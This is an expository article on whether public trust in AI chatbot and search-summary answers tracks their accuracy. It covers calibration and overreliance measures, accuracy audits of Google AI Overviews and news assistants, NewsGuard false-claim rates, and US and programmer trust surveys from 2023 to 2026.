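# Whether public trust in AI answers tracks their accuracy over time

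## What it means for trust to track accuracy

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about facts, health and everyday practical matters, and search engines show AI-written summaries above their links. Both are AI answers, meaning text that someone reads as information and that was written by a language model, a program that produces prose by predicting it piece by piece. Some of that text is wrong, and the errors, which researchers call hallucinations, usually read as smoothly as the rest. Trust tracks accuracy if people's belief in AI answers rises and falls with the share that are correct. A person's trust can match accuracy, or fail to, in its average level, in which answers the person trusts, and in whether it changes when the answers get better or worse.

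When trust doesn't match accuracy, people may accept wrong answers (overreliance) or reject right ones (underreliance). Engineers saw both problems long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the later vocabulary, begins with pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Its example of underreliance is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

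Overreliance and underreliance may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers in India, argues that overreliance is the greater worry. A health worker who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, whereas one who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers. That argument holds where the fallback is good, but someone with nobody else to ask may be rejecting the only right answer available. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) argues that underreliance can do as much harm, citing people who hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate than humans.

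Whether it makes sense to act on an answer depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose that, compared with ignoring the answer, acting on it gains a person G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it is worthwhile on average when p > L/(G + L). The threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 95% when the loss is 19 times the gain. A source that is right nine times in ten is therefore good enough to settle an argument about a film but not to set a drug dose, and a person can use it for one and not the other while holding the same opinion of it.

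### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

That last case only makes sense if trust and reliance are separate. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They use a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude in this model, and reliance is a behaviour. Other factors can interfere with whether trust leads to reliance, such as lack of time, the effort of using the machine, or an operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

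Surveys about AI mostly measure whether a person believes that a source's answers are dependable. Trust in this sense is a belief, while reliance is whether the person then accepts an answer, acts on it, checks it or rejects it. In ordinary speech, people often call both "trust". Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (LLM stands for large language model), surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of chatbots. One respondent reported trusting the information 100% if an error would be acceptable, and "more like 70-80%" if it had to be correct. Higher stakes don't make the answers less accurate, so the respondent probably needed more confidence before acting on them, although a person may also expect high-stakes questions to be harder.

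Because of this gap, a trust rating is weak evidence about behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. A person can rate a system highly just because it agrees with them, or distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Checking also makes behaviour harder to interpret. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong on three of six questions and let them look elsewhere for answers. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Someone who checks a correct answer before accepting it spends extra time but makes no error.

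The remaining term, trustworthiness, describes the system rather than the person using it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls a system trustworthy if it can keep a particular "contract", an explicit statement of what people trust it to do. For an AI answer, the obvious contract is to be right on a stated kind of question. People may trust a system that isn't trustworthy and ignore one that is.

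Jacovi and colleagues also ask what caused the trust, and call it warranted if the cause was the system's trustworthiness. Their example is a model with a handsome interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so a user who trusts the model because of its interface will often turn out to be right. The trust is still unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if someone ruined its predictions and left the interface unchanged. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, draw the same distinction, noting that trust can be appropriate, in that it fits the system, without being warranted. This matters for chatbots because both their prose and their accuracy have improved. If public trust rose over the same years, people might have been responding to the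 accuracy or only to the prose.

### Calibration, discrimination and responsiveness

Trust is calibrated when it matches accuracy, as when a person expects 90% of a chatbot's answers to be right and 90% are. Lee and See call trust that exceeds accuracy "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust", though many later writers prefer "undertrust" for the second. The accuracy figure has to be for the questions the person actually asks, and averaging across subjects can hide errors. Someone who asks equally many medical and geography questions might expect 95% of the medical answers and 85% of the geography answers to be right, when the true figures are 85% and 95%. Their trust is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong for both subjects. Researchers often address this problem with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by how confident people were in them, take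 the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The error is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every band.

Discrimination means trusting right answers more than wrong ones, or accurate systems more than inaccurate ones. Lee and See's closest term is resolution, which they describe as poor when a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust. For example, a person might give an excellent system and a mediocre one almost the same trust rating.

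Responsiveness means that trust changes in the right direction when accuracy changes. Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to measure it that follows directly from their causal definition. An experimenter measures people's trust, changes the system's quality (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), then measures trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A calibrated person can fail this test. Someone who expects 90% accuracy from any chatbot is calibrated when using one that is 90% accurate, but their trust would stay the same if its accuracy changed.

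A single error does not mean that accuracy has changed, so people's reactions to one are easy to misread. Among the respondents of Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. A person who has seen 90 right answers out of 100 and then sees one more wrong answer should lower their estimate of accuracy only from 90% to about 89%. Whether the 49% had good reason to keep the same level of trust depends on what they expected beforehand, which a question about change does not measure. Some of those who reported a loss had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one, and for them a larger drop was reasonable.

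### Counting the two errors

When researchers know which answers were right, they can replace ratings with counts:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{underreliance rate} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

Take a user who reads 100 AI answers, of which 90 are right.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
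|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 85 | 8 | 93 |
| Rejected | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The user accepts 93 of 100 answers, and 90 are right, so the acceptance rate is close to the accuracy rate. But the user accepts 8 of the 10 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 80%, and rejects 5 of the 90 right ones, an underreliance rate of about 6%. Someone who accepted 93 answers at random would accept 9.3 wrong ones on average, so the user's judgement has kept out only about one more error than chance would. A second user who accepts 88 right answers and one wrong one has an acceptance rate of 89%, also close to 90%, but an overreliance rate of only 10%. The two users' acceptance rates differ by just four percentage points, but the second user discriminates much better between right and wrong answers.

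Weather forecasters know that an overall accuracy rate can mislead. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, meteorologists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates this with an invented year of daily rain forecasts. Of the 365 forecasts, 83% are correct, but 38 of the 120 that predicted rain are false alarms, nearly a third. Since it rained on only 105 days, a forecaster who never predicted rain would have been correct 71% of the time.

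However, matching the rate of acceptance to the rate of accuracy is a mistaken goal. A person who cannot tell right answers from wrong, thinks each of 100 answers is 90% likely to be right and faces equal stakes does best to accept them all. That person's trust is perfectly calibrated, yet their overreliance rate is 100%. Raees and Papangelis regard wholesale acceptance as inappropriate even where it improves results, because the user is merely complying with the system. That seems a fair judgment of the user's skill, but it would be odd advice for someone who has no means of checking the answers. The overreliance rate is also a poor measure of harm unless it is multiplied by the number of errors. At 99% accuracy, a user with an overreliance rate of 80% accepts fewer than one wrong answer per 100 answers.

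Published figures also need care because researchers use different denominators, so the same conduct can yield different percentages. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Suppose the first user above had done so. On five of the ten wrong AI answers, the user had already made the same mistake. On the other five, the user began with the right answer but gave it up three times, and so accepted eight of the ten wrong answers, or 80%. On the 90 right AI answers, the user began by disagreeing 15 times and kept the first answer in five of those cases. One formula in the review divides the number of right first answers that AI advice turned into wrong ones by all initial disagreements, which gives 3/20, or 15%. Dividing only by the cases where the user's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong gives 3/5, or 60%.

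People who ask a chatbot because they do not know the answer often have no first answer to count, so it makes sense to divide by all of the AI's wrong answers. A low figure from a study that divides by something else does not contradict a high one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with the help of two AIs, reports that the AIs misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where the team started with the right answer, and that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The 1.7% is a share of the teams' right first answers, not of the AIs' wrong answers, so it cannot be compared directly with the 80%.

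When people rate their confidence instead of simply accepting or rejecting answers, the area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. If ties count as half, the first user in the example scores about 0.57 and the second about 0.94.

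Readers in one study were only slightly better than chance at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The readers' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence, which the readers could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task. Those models are old, and most of the readers had no special knowledge of the subjects, so the figures don't show how well an expert would judge a current system. They do show that a model can have internal information about which of its answers are doubtful that readers don't get from its text.

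### Calibrated confidence and the Brier score

A source that states its confidence can also be calibrated. This means, for example, that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Calibrated trust is different because it is a property of the reader, not of the source's statements.

The usual yardstick comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they thought. In its common modern form, for claims that turn out true or false, the score is

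$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure. His ten sample forecasts score 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

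Imagine three chatbots that each make the same 20 claims, 14 of them true.

| Stated confidence | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on all 20 | 14 true | 0.21 |
| 90% on ten, 50% on ten | 9 true, 5 true | 0.17 |
| 100% on all 20 | 14 true | 0.30 |

A chatbot that says 70% for every claim, and is right 70% of the time, is calibrated but doesn't help readers tell one claim from another. A chatbot that says 90% for some claims and 50% for others, and is right at those rates, is also calibrated, and it gets a better Brier score because it separates the safer claims from the doubtful ones. A chatbot that is always certain gets the worst score of the three. A source also can't improve its expected score by stating a probability it doesn't believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". If a source believes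 a claim has probability *q* and states *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better, and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

It is harder for language models, and for their readers, to identify which answers are wrong than to know the average error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws this distinction and finds that models' confidence signals typically reach an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's errors from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means also withholding more than half of its correct ones. Reducing overreliance this way therefore deprives people of correct answers they wanted.

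### What "over time" means

"Trust over time" can refer to two kinds of change, which call for different kinds of survey. One person's trust may change over months of use as they see more right and wrong answers. Public trust may also change over years as systems improve, newspapers report failures and new people start using AI.

A panel study questions the same people several times, while a repeated cross-section puts the same question to a new sample each time. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 respondents trust AI answers in one year and 500 out of 1,000 in the next. A repeated cross-section would show no change in the level of trust. A panel might find that 150 people had lost their trust and another 150 had gained it. Those changes could be well-founded if the people who lost trust had met more errors.

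Average trust can also change without anyone changing their mind, because the sample includes different people. If 40 users rate their trust in AI answers at an average of 70 out of 100, and then 40 warier people start using chatbots and give an average of 50, the average among users drops to 60. A panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people each time, but some members drop out, perhaps the ones who gave up on AI, and repeated questioning may make those who stay more watchful than other people.

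Neither design measures accuracy. Researchers must get accuracy data from separate tests, whose questions may differ from the ones respondents ask, and the models may change between survey waves. Even if trust and accuracy rose together, this would not establish that trust responds to accuracy. Jacovi's user is often right to trust the system, even though the trust comes from its handsome interface rather than its accuracy.

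In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) set assistants to be always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants' reliance followed accuracy only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The study covered five conversations of up to five minutes each. Most of the reliance research that Raees and Papangelis reviewed treats each interaction as a one-off.

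## How accurate AI answers are, and how that has changed

Test results for Google's Gemini models vary widely, so public trust has no single accuracy rate to follow. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 working alone was wrong 28% of the time, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. The same model writes Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, where it can draw on web pages. An outside test found 9% of those answers wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, journalists put news questions to a free version of Gemini in mid-2025. They found significant problems in 76% of its replies.

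These figures are compatible because the testers asked different questions, used different versions of the model, with and without web search, and counted different things as errors.

### What counts as an error

"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact, but some researchers use the word differently. Oumi, a startup that sells software for checking AI text, uses it for any claim that the model's sources don't support. By that definition, a model hallucinates if it gives the right date but cites a page that doesn't mention it. Faithfully repeating a falsehood from the web doesn't count. The usual meaning is more useful for a reader who just wants a right answer.

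Some false statements in AI answers are invented, and others are out of date. When the BBC asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, its answer included a quotation attributed to the city council that appears in none of its sources. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's reply also gave the date of Francis's death.

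An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes chatbots that gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Omissions are especially common in health answers. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), AI Overviews marked against doctors' marking schemes earned 54% of the points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness.

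Finally, the cited source may not support the claim. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split 7,491 Overviews into about 98,000 claims and compared each with the pages the Overview cited. Those pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, disagreed with one another about 1.4% and did not mention 7.0%. The claims they did not mention may well be true. A claim can also have a source and still be false. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, and a day later Google's AI was repeating the claim.

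### Short factual questions

The best-known test of factual recall is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 questions, each with one indisputable answer. They chose the questions to be hard for GPT-4 because models already did so well on older sets, such as TriviaQA, that the scores no longer separated good models from better ones. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models of 2024, both scored below 40% on SimpleQA. Because the questions were chosen to be hard, these scores are a poor guide to how often the models were wrong in everyday use. Published scores also drop whenever researchers replace an easy test with a harder one, even though the models are the same.

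SimpleQA's graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model's score depends on how the scoring treats abstentions.

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right, of all questions | Right, of those attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 83% | 62.5 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, an average that sits closer to the lower one. Model A makes four times as many errors as Model B, yet it answers a larger share of all questions correctly and has nearly the same F1. Ranking models by that share therefore favours those that guess.

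Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that SimpleQA had near-duplicate questions, an unbalanced choice of topics and wrong answers in its answer key, and cut it down to 1,000 checked questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score on the new version, at 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. Google later reported a figure of 28% wrong for Gemini 3, which is a different kind of score but suggests a large improvement within months. All of these models predate the second half of 2026, so current ones probably do better still.

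These tests measure what a model can recall without looking anything up. Most people now use chatbots and search summaries that can consult the web, and web access makes a big difference to accuracy on short factual questions.

### Google's AI Overviews

For The New York Times, Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two tests, Google moved the Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, so the share of wrong answers fell by two-fifths.

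Over the same period, the Overviews became harder to check. In October, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers, and by February the figure was 56%. Oumi calls an Overview trustworthy only if it is both correct and fully supported, and 39% of the February Overviews met that standard. The 91% accuracy figure covers only the fact that the question asked for, so an Overview that gives the right year and then adds a false detail still counts as correct.

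Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The first objection matters little, since Oumi notes that Gemini models' scores on the original and corrected sets are within about three percentage points of each other. The second is fair. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and people mostly ask easier ones, so the everyday error rate is probably below 9%. A better reason for caution is that AI models marked the answers. Oumi had people check a small sample of the verdicts, including 25 accurate Overviews.

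Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is the most widely repeated number from this audit, and also the weakest. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those wrong. The estimate therefore depends on every search producing an Overview and being as hard as a SimpleQA question. When Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, only 13.7% produced an Overview. At that rate, the total would be nearer seven million wrong answers an hour, and lower still if typical searches are easier than SimpleQA questions. Trending searches are not typical either (half of these were about sport), and 65% of the searches phrased as questions produced an Overview.

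Later audits of the Overviews used different questions, so their results can't be added to the series that runs from 85% to 91%. Google's system may also answer the same query differently seconds later. Full Fact saw similar inconsistency in a handful of cases when it asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks.

### News questions

For the EBU study, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked four assistants the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, in May and June 2025. They judged 2,709 replies and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

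| Assistant (free version) | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants, including Gemini, had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of replies. Gemini stood out because it often failed to link to a source or linked to the wrong one. The journalists also asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users do that, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail.

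How often replies had significant problems depended more on the question than on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on stories that had changed quickly, and they sometimes blended articles from different dates into one account.

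The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results can be compared across the two rounds. Replies with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and those with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 replies in the first round and 237 in the second, the drop in replies with any significant problem is too large to be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy problems could be. Much of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini, whose rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. Neither Perplexity nor ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, improved. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which may have hidden some progress.

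Nobody seems to have repeated the EBU study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still campaigning with the 45% figure in July 2026. The closest follow-up is an audit by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Although this is well above the EBU's 20%, it doesn't show that accuracy has declined, because it covers only elections and counts any factual error, while the EBU counted only significant accuracy problems.

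### False claims in circulation

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots did so 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The change looks different when NewsGuard's figures for refusals, which the EBU also quotes, are included. Without them, it seems to be the clearest evidence that AI answers got worse.

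| Response to the false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected it (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

By 2025, the share of answers that confirmed a false claim had nearly doubled, and the share that debunked one had risen by 14 points. Fewer refusals may not explain the whole rise in errors. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. Fewer refusals alone would explain the whole rise only if the chatbots gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions they used to decline.

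The other change was web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation. Search helps when good pages exist, as they do for most SimpleQA questions, but the promoters of a fresh rumour may publish dozens of pages before any fact-checker writes one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Perplexity, which depends on search, rejected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Claude repeated 10% and Gemini 17%.

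The rate has since fallen somewhat. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts it at just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. In July, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested the six most popular chatbots in the United States on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

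These tests don't form a consistent series, because NewsGuard uses claims that are current at the time and NPR had its own marking rules. They were also all deliberately hostile, so they show how a chatbot responds when someone is trying to plant a falsehood. Google called the NPR queries rare and unrepresentative, and most people rarely ask about Kremlin rumours, so the results cannot be averaged with scores for ordinary questions. Results also vary by language. In a seven-language NewsGuard audit by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, though that count includes refusals.

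### Chatbots compared with web search

For most people, the alternative to an AI that is wrong 20% or 25% of the time is a page of search links, which can also mislead. NPR compared how chatbots and search engines handled false stories. It counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story, and a chatbot as failing when it didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Those summaries varied a lot by product. Google's Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries did not.

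*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured what people believed, whereas NPR looked only at what appeared on the screen. In the study, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of these issues, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

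Both groups came to agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones, but the shifts were small, about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Chatbot users learned as much as search users, as far as the team could tell, and took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. In a second study, with 1,711 people, the team instructed GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for a side, and found no difference from the ordinary version.

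The phrase "as effectively" in the paper's title overstates the result a little. On the scale of the team's statistical model, the average gain from research was 0.26, and the gap between chatbot and search users was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The team had decided beforehand that any gap within 0.05 of zero was negligible, and they cite the fact that their interval contains that whole range as support for no difference. To establish equivalence, however, the interval would have to fit inside the range. Search users could have gained more than chatbot users by about a third of the average gain, or chatbot users could have gained more by half of it. An experiment of this size should still have detected a large harm, such as chatbots leaving people with many false beliefs on these subjects.

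The chatbots could also have produced this result without being very accurate, as long as they were no worse than what people find, skim and remember when they search for themselves. The four issues were familiar, with plenty of good material available, and the chatbots could not search the web. They probably missed some recent facts as a result, but this also kept them away from newly planted false stories of the kind NewsGuard uses.

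### The direction since 2023

Very little of this evidence covers 2023. NewsGuard's figures start in August 2024, SimpleQA dates from that November, and the BBC's first round dates from that December. SimpleQA provides indirect evidence about 2023, because its makers chose questions meant to make GPT-4, that year's leading model, answer wrongly. By February 2026, Google's Overviews were answering 91% of them correctly. The gain comes partly from better models and partly from web search, and users benefit from both.

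AI answers to settled factual questions with one short answer have become much more accurate. Answers about news improved modestly between late 2024 and mid-2025, mostly through better sourcing and context, but the 2026 audits are too different from the earlier ones to show whether that continued. When asked about false claims in circulation, chatbots became more likely to mislead between 2024 and 2025, then reversed part of that increase. Their overall helpfulness on such claims probably rose throughout, since they went from refusing nearly a third of the questions to answering them all.

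If trust tracked accuracy, it would have changed by different amounts for different kinds of questions. A regular user of chatbots would have good reason to trust them much more than in 2023 on which countries hosted the World Cup, but only slightly more, if at all, on how many people died in last week's earthquake.

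## What repeated surveys show about trust since 2023

Americans' confidence in information from AI rose between 2024 and 2026 in one series of polls and stayed flat between 2025 and 2026 in another. Programmers' trust in the accuracy of AI tools fell between 2024 and 2025, though probably by less than reported. All of these polls cover AI output in general, so they cannot show whether people trust AI more on settled facts than on breaking news.

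Few pollsters have asked about trust twice in the same words. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about their use of AI three times in 2025, but its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) measures trust in AI information only once, in November. AP-NORC, the polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press, has asked US adults the same question three times. The results appear in *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) from USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data, and in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Quinnipiac University asked a different question by telephone for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and repeated it for its 2026 poll of the same name. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, kept the wording of its own question the same in its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025).

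| Survey | What it asked | Respondents and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | How much of the time people can "trust the information generated by AI" | 1,562 US adults, April 3–7, 2025; 1,397 US adults, March 19–23, 2026 |
| AP-NORC | How confident people are that information from "artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results" is reliable and factual | 1,017 US adults, October 19–23, 2023; 1,019, July 29–August 8, 2024; 1,036, July 29–August 10, 2026 |
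| Stack Overflow | How much people "trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work | 37,302 programmers and learners worldwide in 2024; 33,244 in 2025 |

The answers were as follows.

| Survey | Date | Most trusting | Middle | Least trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | April 2025 | 22% (most or almost all of the time) | 51% (only some of the time) | 24% (hardly ever) |
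| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 27% |
| USAFacts and AP-NORC | October 2023 | 5% (extremely or very confident) | 33% (somewhat) | 61% (not very or not at all) |
| USAFacts and AP-NORC | August 2024 | 5% | 30% | 64% |
| AP-NORC | August 2026 | 9% | 41% | 49% |
| Stack Overflow | 2024 | 43% (highly or somewhat trust) | 27% (neither) | 30% (somewhat or highly distrust) |
| Stack Overflow | 2025 | 33% | 22% (the remainder) | 46% |

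### The general public

Trust barely changed in the Quinnipiac University polls. With samples of this size, a real rise of more than about three points in the most trusting group is unlikely. Over the same 11 months, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Part of that increase may come from a change in the questionnaire. In 2025, interviewers didn't read the list of activities to anyone who had already said they never used AI tools. In 2026, people had to volunteer that they had never used them, and hearing the list may have reminded some people that they had.

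In AP-NORC's surveys, the share of adults who were at least somewhat confident in AI information rose from 35% in 2024 to 50% in 2026, far more than sampling error could explain. Most of the increase came from people who answered "somewhat", and AP-NORC (2026) describes confidence as having only "improved somewhat". Confidence did not change detectably between October 2023 and August 2024.

The same polls measured how much Americans trust 15 sources for information about the government. The share with little or no trust in AI chatbots fell from 81% to 71%, the largest fall for any of the 15. Chatbots were still the least trusted source in 2026, but they had gained on almost all the others. This was not part of a general rise in trust, since AP-NORC found that the share with high trust in the federal government's information on health care meanwhile dropped from 26% to 16%.

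These results may not conflict with Quinnipiac's. AP-NORC did not ask its question between August 2024 and July 2026, so confidence could have risen before Quinnipiac's first poll or after its second. The answer options may also hide some changes in confidence, since a person who went from "not very" to "somewhat" confident could have answered "only some of the time" in both Quinnipiac polls. But Quinnipiac's "hardly ever" group did not shrink, and it should have shrunk a little if many people had become more confident.

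Other polls show how much the level of trust depends on the wording. In December 2025, 34% of US adults had high or very high confidence in AI tools, according to University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2026). In August 2025, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* asked 5,153 adults about those summaries. Of those who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Within about a year, four American polls put the share of people with strong trust at 6%, 34%, 21% and 9%, so subtracting any one of these figures from an accuracy rate would be a mistake.

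The South Carolina tracker began in June 2024, when the University of South Carolina (2024) surveyed 1,061 adults from a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. Its respondents have become more positive about AI's effect on society, and by December 2025 a majority saw it as good. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, only 14% expected AI to do more to help society than to hurt it over the next ten years. The South Carolina question didn't specify that period, but the gap is wide enough that its sample is probably friendlier to AI.

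The tracker also reports that the share of non-users who cited lack of trust as a reason for not using AI doubled within a year. That could happen without anyone losing trust. As people who lacked only access or a reason to try AI start using it, those who distrust it make up a larger share of the remaining non-users.

### Programmers

Stack Overflow has published two sets of figures for the recent fall in programmers' trust in AI. Its survey pages show 43% trusting AI's accuracy in 2024 and 33% in 2025, while *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a drop from 40% to 29%. The second set seems to leave out people who "highly trust" AI, because the "somewhat trust" answers alone were 40.3% and 29.6%. Trust had been steady before that, rising one point from 2023 to 2024 according to Stack Overflow's owner, Prosus (2024).

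Both versions show a fall of about ten points, but Stack Overflow appears to have asked only AI users in 2024 and all respondents in 2025. In 2024, the trust question received 37,302 answers, nearly matching the number of respondents who were using AI tools, about 37,600. In 2025, it received 33,244, nearly matching the number who answered the question about AI use, including the 22% who did not use AI.

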